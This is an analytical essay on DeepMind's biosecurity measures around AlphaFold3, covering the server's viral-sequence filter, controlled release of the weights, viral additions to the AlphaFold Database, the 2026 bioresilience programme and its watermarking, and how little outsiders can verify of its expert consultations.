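DeepMind concluded that AlphaFold3 was safe to release but still added one visible safeguard at launch. AlphaFold Server, the free website for running the model, blocks requests involving any of a small number of viral proteins. Six months later, DeepMind released the code and began giving the weights to approved researchers, who could then run AlphaFold3 on their own computers.

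### The block on AlphaFold Server

Griffin and colleagues presented the block as a trial. Other people had proposed screening users' requests as a safeguard for AI tools in biology, and DeepMind wanted to explore how well it works before more powerful models arrive. This is compatible with the company's view that AlphaFold3 brought no material uplift. Even though a low-risk model doesn't need a filter, it is a good place to test one because a request the filter misses is unlikely to do much harm.

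Companies that make DNA to order already had experience with a similar task, and an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, had committed to screening customers' orders. But AlphaFold Server returns a file, unlike the physical material these companies ship. Most people who want the structure of a dangerous virus's protein are probably trying to treat or prevent the disease, so a strict filter on a prediction tool could easily block more useful research than harmful research.

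Deciding what to block is also hard. Griffin and colleagues listed better agreement on "biological sequences of concern" as a challenge for future work, which suggests that DeepMind had no agreed list to adopt in 2024. The company kept the block narrow, took steps to reduce the number of legitimate requests it stopped by mistake, and invited feedback from specialists in AI safety and biosecurity.

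A researcher who submits sequences to AlphaFold Server normally gets a structure within minutes. A blocked request appears in the researcher's history with a special icon, like any other failed job, and clicking on it shows the exact error. EMBL-EBI's *A step-by-step guide to generating predictions with AlphaFold Server* explains that one possible cause is a sequence "highly similar" to one from a viral pathogen on a restricted list, and refers users to the server's FAQ for details. It doesn't mention a way to appeal, which would matter to a vaccine researcher whose work the filter had stopped.

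According to EMBL-EBI, fewer than 0.1% of all jobs fail, and the share blocked by the filter must be smaller still because that figure includes technical faults. The filter therefore affects very few users, but it could still be a nuisance for virologists. If 1% of jobs involved viral proteins and the filter caused half of all failures, it would block up to one viral job in 20. Those two assumptions are invented, and DeepMind would need to publish the real figures for anyone to judge how well the trial worked.

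Griffin and colleagues hoped to share lessons from the trial with others working on screening. It is unclear whether Google DeepMind has done so. In its July 2026 post on biosecurity, the company described how it prevents misuse of its models but did not mention the trial. It may have shared results privately, for example through the Frontier Model Forum. The most useful result would be how many blocked requests came from people doing legitimate research, since that would help other developers decide whether similar filters are worth using.

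### The code and the weights

DeepMind said it launched AlphaFold3 only as a website to balance researchers' access against its commercial interests, since Isomorphic Labs was using the model to discover drugs. Scientists objected that they could not reproduce the results without the code, and DeepMind soon promised to release it within six months, according to a Nature report reposted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*.

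The terms of the 11 November 2024 release mostly concern commercial use. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) reports that universities, non-profits, research institutes, and educational, journalism and government bodies may use the weights for non-commercial purposes. The same limit applies to the model's output. The Nature report described access more narrowly, as open only to scientists with an academic affiliation. The code's licence also prohibits commercial use.

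To get the weights, a researcher must fill in a form with accurate, up-to-date information. Google aims to answer within two or three business days. Google DeepMind states on its code page that people may use the weights only if they received them directly from Google, so a researcher can't pass a copy to a colleague. Monash University in Australia provides the software and reference databases on its shared research computer, but each user must request the weights from Google. The university says this is to make sure users understand the legal limits.

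Screening applicants can be a useful biosecurity measure because it can take account of who is asking, which a filter on sequences can't. How useful Google's form is depends on what its staff look for. Two or three days is long enough to confirm that someone works at a university, but probably too short to seriously investigate what they plan to do.

The block is a feature of the AlphaFold Server website, where requests pass through Google's computers. DeepMind does not appear to have announced an equivalent for copies that researchers run themselves. Those copies, released to approved researchers in November, also support a wider range of ligands (molecules that bind to a protein) and chemical modifications than the website does.

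DeepMind doesn't appear to have announced a new biosecurity review for this release either, possibly because the May assessment already covered it. Griffin and colleagues concluded that AlphaFold3 "can be safely released" and did not limit that conclusion to access through a website. Their comparison with other structure predictors concerned what the model can do rather than how people access it, so if the comparison was sound, it also applied to a copy at a university.

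But there are signs that they considered only the website. Their list of measures includes storing and serving the model within Google's infrastructure, which is no longer true of every copy once outsiders hold the weights. DeepMind also promised the code only after scientists complained, so a wider release was probably not part of the plan the experts discussed. The two kinds of release should be considered separately, because a company that can close a website still can't recall copies of a model. DeepMind could have settled the matter in November by saying that the original assessment had covered both.

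### Open models of similar design

DeepMind's control over the weights soon mattered less, because other developers built similar models. Chai Discovery, an American start-up, released Chai-1 in September 2024, two months before AlphaFold3's code. In November, MIT researchers released Boltz-1 with open code and weights. By 2026 the open models included Boltz-1's successor, Boltz-2, which features in Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*.

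The AlphaFold3 paper had described the method in detail in May, so these developers were able to copy it in about half a year without DeepMind's weights. For a skilled team with enough computing power, the paper was probably the most important part of the release. Yet the debate about openness focused on the code and weights, and the security measures that Griffin and colleagues list also protect only the model itself. A full assessment of AlphaFold3 would have to treat publishing the method as a release in its own right and estimate how long others would take to copy it.

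Some later models have fewer restrictions than AlphaFold3. ESMFold2, which the research organisation Biohub released in 2026, is fully open source and allows commercial use. The protein researcher Sergey Ovchinnikov expects many people to try it, according to Scientific American's *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins* (2026). He also said other open models had achieved impressive results at predicting how proteins interact, one of AlphaFold3's main advances.

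By contrast, Isomorphic Labs has kept its drug design engine, IsoDDE, private. IsoDDE, which the company presented in February 2026, is a more powerful successor to AlphaFold3, and Scientific American reports that scientists working on open tools had to guess how to match it. Isomorphic Labs sells its expertise in drug discovery, so commercial reasons are enough to explain the secrecy. Even so, keeping the method private may delay imitators longer than withholding AlphaFold3's weights did.

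### Viral proteins in the AlphaFold Database

While AlphaFold Server was blocking a few viral proteins, DeepMind and EMBL-EBI were preparing to add many to the AlphaFold Database. The database had contained few viral proteins. According to its website, they were left out until it could better handle polyproteins, long chains that many viruses make and that enzymes then cut into working proteins. A prediction for the uncut chain can be misleading because the pieces function separately. DeepMind and EMBL-EBI may also have had security reasons, but neither appears to have given any.

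AlphaFold2 also has difficulty with viruses, because it needs related sequences to work well. When the database began accepting large collections of predictions from other research groups, EMBL-EBI said the aim was to fill gaps, particularly for organisms with limited sequence data. Specialists can sometimes improve on DeepMind's original automated run. Richard Wheeler of the University of Edinburgh said his group's collection improved many of the predictions for the parasites that cause sleeping sickness and leishmaniasis.

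EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database welcomes community datasets* lists two viral datasets among the first collections. The Big Fantastic Virus Database (BFVD), from Seoul National University, contributed over 350,000 predictions. Viro3D, from the University of Glasgow, contributed over 85,000 for more than 4,400 viruses. Together they make up less than 0.2% of the database, and a collection of bacterial proteins added at the same time was about 40 times as large. Joe Grove of the Glasgow centre called the viral predictions an "invaluable stockpile of molecular knowledge" for tackling current and future viral threats.

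The announcement does not mention a biosecurity review. A collection has to use AlphaFold2 and have a strong scientific justification. EMBL-EBI also asks for a coherent scientific theme and a description of the data's quality, according to *Getting help and providing feedback*, its page for prospective contributors. The database team then decides whether the collection is suitable and, if so, asks for more information. The team may consider misuse during this process, but the published criteria concern only scientific value.

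It may seem inconsistent for DeepMind to block some viral proteins on one website while helping to publish hundreds of thousands on another. There are good reasons to treat the two differently, however:

- The database holds finished predictions for proteins that scientists have already catalogued. The server makes new predictions for whatever sequence a user enters, including altered or invented ones.
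- AlphaFold3 can show how a viral protein binds to DNA, RNA or a drug-like molecule, which usually reveals more about what the protein does than its shape alone. The new collections come from the older model.
- The research groups had already put both viral collections online. Adding them to a larger database made them easier to find and search, but did not make secret information public.

The block was also an experiment in screening, so DeepMind may not have considered the structures it withheld dangerous in themselves. The Protein Data Bank had offered experimental structures of viral proteins for years.

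These reasons support publishing most viral predictions, but a review could still have been useful. Viral proteins include those of harmless plant viruses and those of viruses that could cause a pandemic, and someone with relevant expertise could have checked whether a few deserved separate treatment. The check would have taken little work compared with producing the collections. If EMBL-EBI or DeepMind carried one out, publishing even a short description would help other databases that face the same decision.

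### The bioresilience programme

On 16 July 2026, DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs presented their bioresilience programme, which covers both the misuse of AI models and disease outbreaks. It was DeepMind's largest biosecurity announcement since AlphaFold3. DeepMind reported more than 15 partnerships over the previous year with government bodies, biosecurity organisations and research groups.

Unlike the experts DeepMind consulted about AlphaFold, some of these partners have names. AI News' *Examining Google DeepMind AI bioresilience push* (2026), which describes a longer version of the announcement, lists four:

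- Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American government laboratory
- the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models
- the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development
- the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical research centre in London

Outsiders can ask these organisations what they did, which is an improvement on an anonymous panel. But being a partner does not mean an organisation assessed the model's risks. Livermore plans to use AlphaFold3 to design antibodies, including one against the whole family of viruses that includes Ebola. Like the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative in 2021, it is a scientific user with no stated part in judging the model's risks. Its plan also shows how readily a structure predictor becomes part of design work, two years after DeepMind emphasised that AlphaFold was not a biodesign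 tool.

The programme describes more thorough testing than DeepMind reported for AlphaFold3, but the testing is for general-purpose models like Gemini. For these models, DeepMind works out how someone might cause harm, tests whether the model would help, adds safeguards, and monitors use. According to AI News, the tests include red-teaming, in which experts deliberately try to get dangerous help from the model, and randomised controlled trials. The trials measure uplift directly by randomly dividing people into groups with and without the model and comparing how well they do.

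DeepMind also acknowledged that combining Gemini with specialised biology models, AI agents and outside databases will make it more capable in biology. In 2024 the company had left such combinations for future work. It now plans to work on ways to evaluate agents over the next six to twelve months, so it may eventually test Gemini with access to a structure predictor. AI News doesn't report that it has done so yet.

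DeepMind's earlier conclusions about AlphaFold relied heavily on the difficulty of turning a digital file into a physical threat. The company wants the United States to require companies to screen DNA orders, and supports the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, a bill that would do this but that Congress had not passed when the programme was announced. DeepMind also warned that AI-designed sequences were making existing screening methods less reliable. If that is right, one of the barriers that made AlphaFold2 look safe in 2021 has weakened, although AlphaFold is only part of the cause.

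#### A watermark for biology

One of the programme's projects led to a safeguard that works with AlphaFold3. *SynthID Bio* (Kohli, Stutz and colleagues, September 2026) introduced a family of watermarks for synthetic biology, which are hidden patterns that a computer can detect but that leave the molecule working as intended. DeepMind retrained a small part of AlphaFold3's network so that its predicted coordinates carry the pattern (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google's SynthID Bio can watermark AI-designed protein binders without breaking them*). The watermark is in the model's weights, so it appears whoever runs the model. Predictions remain as accurate as before.

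DeepMind also watermarked the amino acid sequences of newly designed proteins. It tested the proteins in the laboratory against three targets, including part of the spike protein of the COVID-19 virus. The marked proteins bound as often and as tightly as unmarked ones. A company that makes DNA to order could check orders for the mark and take it as a sign that the design came from a model with safeguards. This could save time, because AI tools now produce many unfamiliar sequences that companies can't easily confirm are safe.

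The AlphaFold3 version would not help with DNA orders in the same way, because an order contains a sequence, while AlphaFold3's watermark is in the positions of the atoms and the user's sequence is unchanged. The watermark would mainly be useful in public archives such as the Protein Data Bank, where it could reveal that a submitted structure came from a computer. That would protect the scientific record and may prevent bad biosecurity decisions based on mislabelled data, but it wouldn't stop anyone from making a prediction.

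The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) welcomed the work as a proof of concept. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* accepts that a watermark does not by itself prevent deliberate misuse, and recommends combining it with other checks on orders and customers. DeepMind likewise describes the watermark as one layer among several and lists resistance to deliberate tampering as an unsolved problem. Researchers who received AlphaFold3's weights in 2024 have copies that predate the watermark, and it is unclear whether DeepMind will ask them to switch.

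#### Access for trusted researchers

DeepMind is offering its newest systems to selected partners first. According to AI News, these partners include scientists at the US Department of Energy's national laboratories, who are getting Co-Scientist, an AI research assistant. In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) lists DeepMind as a research partner that will "look to provide" trusted access to Gemini and specialised science models.

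This is a third approach to access, after AlphaFold2's open release and AlphaFold3's application form. It allows DeepMind to support defensive research before deciding whether a wider release is safe. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* reports that the company's safety framework counts such arrangements as "low-risk" restricted releases, not public deployments. That classification is reasonable if the partners are few and well vetted, but less so as their number grows, because each partner adds people who could misuse a system or have their access stolen. The July announcement does not explain how DeepMind decides whom to trust.

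Helen King, the vice-president who co-chairs DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, told Axios that the company would not launch a model that reached a "critical capability level" without suitable safeguards, and that its tests showed no model had reached that level. She was talking about frontier AI and did not say whether the rule would apply to a specialised structure predictor. DeepMind never described a comparable threshold for AlphaFold2 or AlphaFold3.

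AlphaFold appears in the programme almost entirely as a source of benefits. DeepMind counts more than 10,000 infectious disease publications that have cited it over five years, and plans to add more structures to the AlphaFold Database that could help with vaccines and treatments. DeepMind does not revisit its conclusions about the risks of AlphaFold2 in 2021 or AlphaFold3 in 2024, and AI News reports no new assessment of either model.

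## How much outsiders can check

Anyone who doubts DeepMind's conclusions about AlphaFold2 or AlphaFold3 has to rely mostly on two company accounts: the September 2022 post by Kavukcuoglu and colleagues and the May 2024 document by Griffin and colleagues.

| Question | AlphaFold2 | AlphaFold3 |
|---|---|---|
| Did DeepMind disclose the consultation, and when? | Yes, apparently a year after release | Yes, on launch day |
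| Did it name the experts? | No, only some of their fields | No, only some of their fields |
| Did it publish the questions it asked them? | No, only the broad questions it was asking itself | No, only the topic (benefits and risks) |
| Did it publish their answers or disagreements? | A summary of common themes, with no disagreements | No |
| Did it state payments and conflicts of interest? | No | No |
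| Can readers see what the advice changed? | One clear change: DeepMind kept low-confidence predictions | No |

DeepMind disclosed the second consultation much sooner, but revealed less about what the advisers thought. Griffin and colleagues do report some opinions of unnamed "practitioners", for example that a lot of information about toxins is already freely available online. They don't say whether DeepMind consulted any of these practitioners.

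Outsiders can only partly check the one clear change. Anyone can see that the AlphaFold Database includes low-confidence predictions, but only DeepMind can confirm that it would have left them out without the experts' advice.

### When DeepMind disclosed the consultations

In the launch post for the AlphaFold Database on 22 July 2021, Hassabis described the work with EMBL-EBI and several early scientific users but did not mention asking anyone about risks. Kahn did not mention any such consultation either in a long Fortune article the same day, which drew on an interview with Hassabis. At a press conference before the launch, someone asked whether other Alphabet businesses had received the predictions early. Hassabis called this "all confidential information", then added that DeepMind had worked with "many, many beta partners" to learn what biologists would find useful.

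The earliest known public mention of the risk consultation is a single sentence that Hassabis wrote on 28 July 2022, when announcing the larger database, though there may be an earlier one in a talk or interview. The newsletter article *DeepMind’s AlphaFold Release Launches Era of ‘Digital Biology’ Powered by AI* reported that sentence under the heading "Potential Risks Not Detailed, Yet". Kavukcuoglu and colleagues provided limited details seven weeks later.

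By July 2022 more than 500,000 researchers had used the database and the code had been public for a year, so someone who thought DeepMind had consulted the wrong people could no longer influence the release. The delay also makes the summary less reliable as a record of what the experts thought in 2020 or 2021. After a year without any known misuse, a writer can easily play down earlier worries without meaning to. Notes from the time would show whether that happened, but DeepMind has not published any.

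Few people were asking about AI and biological misuse in 2021, and DeepMind may have been silent then simply because it didn't think anyone would be interested. By 2024 it knew people would be, and it published the AlphaFold3 document on launch day under the names of eight employees. Readers therefore know who is responsible for the reasoning, but not who advised them.

### What "more than 50 experts" shows

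When Jumper told Kahn that AlphaFold3's benefits far outweighed its marginal risk, he attributed that conclusion to Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, not to the more than 50 experts they had consulted. Griffin and colleagues make the same distinction, writing that DeepMind consulted experts "to understand their view" and that "we have also concluded" the model is safe to release. DeepMind doesn't appear to have claimed that the experts endorsed the release, but a reader who sees the number of experts next to the conclusion could easily assume that they did.

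DeepMind could truthfully say that it had consulted 50 experts no matter how many of them agreed with the conclusion. Few of them may have had a view on the release as a whole. A DNA synthesis specialist and a virologist could each have been reassuring about their own subject without anyone asking them whether DeepMind should release AlphaFold3. In that case, the overall judgement was DeepMind's own. Some of the 50 may also have advised only on AlphaFold2.

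The account of the AlphaFold2 consultation by Kavukcuoglu and colleagues is only a little more informative. They write that "many experts" favoured free access, which could mean 10 of the 30 experts or 25 of them. The others may have agreed less strongly, had no opinion, or wanted tighter control.

Who disagreed also matters. Suppose five of 50 experts opposed a release. That would be fairly reassuring if the five came from different fields but alarming if they were five of the panel's six virologists, and readers couldn't tell which from the totals alone.

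Other organisations also rely on unpublished conversations, but some make clearer what the experts contributed. In its July 2026 brief on AI agents and biological tools, the Frontier Model Forum credits "conversations with experts" with identifying two broad categories of risk, although readers can't check what those experts said.

### How others used and questioned the claim

The AlphaFold3 consultation got public attention mainly because of the dispute over the missing code. Scientists sent Nature a letter of protest on 14 May 2024, and GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports that more than 1,000 had signed it by the end of the month.

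Nature's editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, brought biosecurity into the dispute when she told Retraction Watch (*Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*, 2024) that the journal considers many factors when it decides on access to data and code, "including the potential implications for biosecurity". She was describing Nature's general approach, and did not say that biosecurity had been decisive for AlphaFold3 or what the journal knew about the model's risks.

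GEN followed Skipper's statement with Jumper's claim about the 50 experts, which it introduced with "However". The contrast is fair, because if DeepMind was right that the benefits far outweighed a marginal risk, biosecurity was a weak reason for withholding the code.

In *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source* (2024), Bryce Johnson, a doctoral student working on computational protein engineering, noted that DeepMind had given commercial reasons for limiting access but had never explicitly cited biosecurity. The only "semi-relevant" statement Johnson could find was the line about 50 experts in the launch announcement. Johnson seems to have missed the longer document by Griffin and colleagues, which would have helped the argument because it concludes that AlphaFold3 is safe to release.

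Johnson argued that if DeepMind really was worried about misuse, it should have said so, and Nature should have required it to publish the code without the full model, as DeepMind had done for AlphaMissense. Other scientists could then have examined the method, and anyone who wanted a working copy would have had to spend a lot of time and money rebuilding the model.

DeepMind may have imposed the restriction for security as well as revenue, but its quick promise of a wider release suggests that security was not the main reason.

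These articles don't corroborate the number of experts. Kahn got it from Jumper, GEN repeated what Jumper had reportedly told the press, and Johnson took it from DeepMind's announcement. None quotes anyone identified as a participant.

### What Nature's reviewers saw

Abramson and colleagues name three peer reviewers at the end of the AlphaFold3 paper: Justas Dapkunas, Roland Dunbrack and Hashim Al-Hashimi. There is no public evidence that any of them saw a biosecurity assessment. The paper states that "Code is not provided" but gives no reason for withholding it.

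Dunbrack has described part of the review publicly. According to the letter he co-signed, he repeatedly asked for the code and did not get it. He also told the editors that publishing without code would be a mistake, GEN reports, and Nature then published a revised version without letting him review it. If the editors didn't show him the final paper, it would be a little surprising if they had shown him a confidential risk assessment, though they could have sent one to someone else.

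Under its policy on *Dual Use Research of Concern*, Springer may seek expert advice on a worrying manuscript and require a separate peer review of its dual-use risk. The policy is aimed at information that someone could directly misapply to pose a significant threat. The editors may reasonably have decided that a paper on structure prediction did not qualify, but it is unknown whether they considered the question.

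The missing code also made it harder to check DeepMind's conclusion about risk, which depends on a comparison with other structure predictors. One of the main tests in the paper used 428 structures of proteins bound to small molecules. Outsiders could not repeat this test on AlphaFold Server at launch, because the server accepted only a fixed list of small molecules. Even without that restriction, the limit of ten predictions a day meant the test would have taken 43 days from one account.

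Outsiders can check much more than they could before November 2024. Academics who obtain the weights can run AlphaFold3 and its rivals on the same problems and measure the difference in performance, including on harmless problems chosen to resemble ones that matter for biosecurity. They would still have to judge how useful that difference would be to an attacker, but they could do all this without knowing which experts DeepMind consulted. Outsiders can now check the technical basis of DeepMind's conclusion much more easily than they can check the consultation.

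### Payment and conflicts of interest

Abramson and colleagues disclose that all but three of the AlphaFold3 paper's 48 authors have commercial interests in the work. The authors' organisations had also filed patent applications on it. Two of those with an interest, Jumper and Kohli, co-wrote the biosecurity document. Griffin and colleagues include no statement of interests in that document, although it makes it obvious that they work for the company whose model they are assessing.

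Readers know less about the outside experts. Neither account of the consultations mentions whether DeepMind paid them. Payment would not be improper, since specialists often charge for their time, and a fixed fee for a day's work is unlikely to change anyone's opinion about biological weapons. But a large research grant from Google, or the hope of one, might make an adviser more reluctant to object.

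DeepMind could have disclosed its advisers' financial ties without naming anyone, for example by stating how many it had paid and how many had received other funding from Alphabet. If no adviser had such ties, saying so would have made the consultation more credible.

### The case for confidentiality

DeepMind had good reasons to keep some things private. Confidentiality encourages frank advice and spares advisers unwanted attention, and people who work in national security may be unable to take part without it. Publishing the assessment could also be dangerous, because a clear explanation of how AlphaFold3 might be misused would help an attacker.

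These reasons justify withholding some items on the list but not others.

Specific threat scenarios, such as which proteins someone might study and which other tools they would need, are dangerous information, which is a strong reason to withhold them. That danger could justify removing many pages from the Ethics and Safety Assessment, but not withholding the assessors' likelihood scale or their definition of a "material" increase in risk.

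Protecting advisers is a good reason not to name those who want to stay anonymous. But DeepMind could have asked the 50 whether they were willing to be named, and some might have agreed. Nature named all three reviewers of the AlphaFold3 paper, at least one of whom strongly criticized how it was published.

The need for candour justifies not reporting who said what. It is a weaker reason for not reporting the group's answers, because DeepMind could have summarised them without attribution. It is no reason to withhold the questions, which DeepMind presumably wrote itself.

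None of this explains why DeepMind has not said how many biosecurity specialists it consulted, or whether anyone disagreed. A sentence such as "14 of the 50 worked mainly on biosecurity, and two of them opposed the release" (invented numbers) would not help an attacker or identify anyone. Even in 2021, DeepMind could have written that opinions were divided. The best objection to giving more detail is that so few people worked on AI and biosecurity in 2020 that colleagues might have guessed who the dissenters were. That could be true of a group of two or three, but it is much less plausible for 2024, when the field was larger.

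Microsoft has publicly acknowledged disagreement among the outsiders it consulted, and on more sensitive material. *When AI Meets Biology* describes research whose methods malicious actors could have exploited if Microsoft had published them openly. The company delayed disclosure until protective measures were in place, and consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts about what to publish. It reported that "opinions varied", with some urging full transparency and others restraint. A disagreement about how much to publish is easier for a company to admit than one about whether its product is safe, but the example shows that a company can acknowledge dissent without revealing names or hazardous details.

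DeepMind may have promised its first advisers complete confidentiality, and if so, it should keep that promise. It could have offered the later advisers different terms, such as withholding their names but publishing the range of their views.

Another option is to let a trusted outsider read everything. Financial auditors see a company's private records and publish only their opinion of its accounts. A government institute could likewise read the full assessment and the experts' comments, then state publicly whether DeepMind's summary was fair. This would protect the advisers and keep dangerous details private, and readers would not have to rely on the company's own account. DeepMind has not reported any review of this kind for either model.

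### Voluntary and required assessment

Three months after the AlphaFold3 launch, Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues argued in *AI and biosecurity*, a policy article in Science, that governments should not leave such assessments to developers. They welcomed voluntary commitments to test biological models but wrote that they "cannot stand alone". They pointed out that society doesn't rely on scientists' voluntary ethical agreements alone to protect people in medical experiments or to make sure that laboratories handle live Ebola virus safely.

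They argued that voluntary assessment would fall short because academics are under pressure to publish quickly, developers often lack expertise in biosecurity, and there is no standard way to evaluate the risk. The first two reasons apply only partly to DeepMind, because its pressures are more commercial than academic and it consulted outside experts where it lacked expertise. The third applies fully, since DeepMind chose its own test and the threshold for passing it, which it has not published.

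Bloomfield and colleagues proposed giving a US federal agency the power to require an independent evaluation before a model's release and to impose safety measures if necessary. They wanted the reviews to be quick and to start from a presumption in favour of openness. The evaluators would set thresholds in advance, so that everyone could tell whether a model had crossed one. They could use harmless substitutes for dangerous tests.

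They also wanted evaluations to account for how other people could modify a model after its release. As a precaution, the developers of Evo, a model trained on genomes, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. Within weeks of its release, other scientists trained it further on viruses that infect humans. The viruses were harmless, but the extra training undid the precaution. Griffin and colleagues don't discuss modified versions of AlphaFold3.

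Bloomfield and colleagues used the AlphaFold series as an example of why rules should cover private companies as well as government-funded laboratories, but their own proposal would probably not have covered AlphaFold3. They wanted to start with two narrow groups of models. The first was models trained with very large amounts of biological data and computing power, for example more than 10^26 operations. AlphaFold3 almost certainly used far less computing power than that. The second was models trained on especially sensitive data that is not widely accessible, such as new data linking a virus's genes to its ability to cause pandemics. AlphaFold3's training data came from public sources. Bloomfield and colleagues didn't expect the models of 2024 to pose a substantial risk, so they might not have minded this gap.

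DeepMind's defenders could reply that it had no duty to publish anything. Anshul Kundaje, a Stanford geneticist and computer scientist, criticized the AlphaFold3 paper but wrote in a letter quoted by GEN that companies have no obligation to share details of their products. DeepMind voluntarily published seven pages on biosecurity, and many developers of biological models have published nothing comparable. If critics attack only the companies that disclose something, others may decide it is safer to disclose nothing.

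This is a good answer to anyone who accuses DeepMind of breaking a rule, but it doesn't make the conclusion better supported. Kundaje also said that companies that skip the usual standards should not get the credit that comes with peer review. By the same reasoning, DeepMind may keep its assessment private, but readers may then treat its conclusion as a company's opinion of its own product. Griffin and colleagues also set themselves a higher standard than the law did, writing that it was important "to outline how we reached this conclusion". Without the test results or the experts' views, readers can see what steps were taken but can't follow the reasoning behind the conclusion.

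### Rules in 2026

It is unclear whether any rule in force in 2026 would require DeepMind to disclose more if it released a similar model today.

In July 2026, the United States did not yet have a settled system for testing advanced models before release. Owen Larter, who leads Google DeepMind's work on frontier AI policy, told Axios he hoped a process begun under a Trump administration executive order would produce a "durable framework". That week, Hassabis proposed a standards body funded by industry, staffed by technical experts and answerable to the US government. Both were talking about frontier AI, which might not include a specialised structure predictor like AlphaFold.

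In Britain, UKRI's *Statement on research with potential misuse risk* covers biological research that is meant to be beneficial but could be misused, which is broad enough to include AlphaFold. But UKRI is a public research funder and the statement is its policy, not a law, so a company that pays for its own research would not normally have to follow it.

The European Union's AI Act is harder to interpret. It imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. The 2026 paper on ESM3, the protein design model, argues that ESM3 belongs in this category, but a model that only predicts structures is a less obvious fit.

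A rule that requires DeepMind to assess a model may not require it to publish the assessment. If a regulator required DeepMind to consult experts and submit the results privately, the regulator could check them, but the public would still not know who the experts were or whether they had agreed.
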